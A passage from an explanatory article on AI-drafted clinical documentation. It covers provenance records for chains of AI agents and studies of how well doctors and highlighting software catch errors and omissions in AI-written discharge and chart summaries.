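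The health standard doesn't fill this gap either. The July draft from HL7 suggested recording tool calls and exchanges between agents as provenance, but called such workflows complex to capture. At the August meeting, John Moehrke, another contributor to the guide, agreed that it does not cover chains of AI models. Sussdorff's team handles them by saving each step's output as a separate record with its own provenance, which keeps the history but multiplies the number of records.

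### Can a reviewer catch what is left?

Many of these repairs end by sending a doubtful record to a person. In 2026 a children's emergency department tested how well that works. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, summarises the trial, which compared 58 discharge documents drafted by AI with 59 assembled from templates. Doctors reviewed the drafts before signing them:

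| Error in the draft | Corrected by doctors |
|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 18 of 22 |
| Abbreviation expanded to the wrong words | 6 of 22 |

The second kind is a true misreading, since the abbreviation was correct until the model expanded it. Such errors look plausible because an abbreviation like "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and either would be normal in a medical record. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were not signing without reading. None of the mistakes left in the final medical records counted as seriously consequential, but a trial of 58 drafts from one hospital could easily have missed a rare, dangerous one.

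*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first, for the same reasons. The paper is about models that check doctors, but the argument applies equally to doctors who check models. If a model assigned a high probability to a wrong expansion, a busy doctor will probably find it plausible too.

Other studies found that reviewers miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors. In their census of AI scribes, they also cite a vendor's study in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. They take this as a sign that people overlook errors, though false alarms by the automated reviewer may explain some of the gap.

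Omissions are especially hard to notice for a reviewer who hasn't read the source. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. The comments were mostly positive. Physicians who found inaccuracies reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts, though the study could count only what they noticed. One summary described a patient's moderate heart-valve disease as "severe", which could have led to the wrong treatment.

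Software can point reviewers to likely errors. The software in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) highlights source sentences that a summary seems to have missed and summary sentences that seem to have no support. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, did 75 reviews, about half of them with the highlighting. Without it, they found 50.4% of the important omissions. With it, 79.0% were marked by the clinicians, the software or both. Reviews took a little over 11 minutes with or without the highlighting.

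The 79.0% includes the software's highlights even if the clinician did nothing about them. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3%, which could be chance. In a model's check of the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the highlighting. The clinicians also edited invented sentences about as often whether or not the software had flagged them. There is therefore little evidence that the warnings improved the final text.

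The highlighting also becomes less selective as documents get longer. To meet its target for missed omissions, the software had to highlight 26% to 29% of the source sentences in short documents, but 62% to 72% in long ones. For one hospital's discharge records, that meant highlighting about 236 sentences per patient, so a reviewer might as well read the whole record. Even then, Bedi and colleagues found that the software failed to highlight at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the long documents.

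Careful review uses up the time that AI drafting was supposed to save. TechTarget reports on a study of AI-drafted discharge summaries. More than 65% of the clinicians thought the drafts had saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant.

*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* suggests having the physician write the note and the model check it instead. It argues that reviewing many AI notes tires physicians and may erode their diagnostic skills. Physicians who write their own notes at least choose the hedges themselves. But the model would still be poor at noticing what they left out, and physicians would lose a drafting tool that many find a relief. In the study that TechTarget describes, physicians who used the drafts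 saved almost no time, but their average work exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20.
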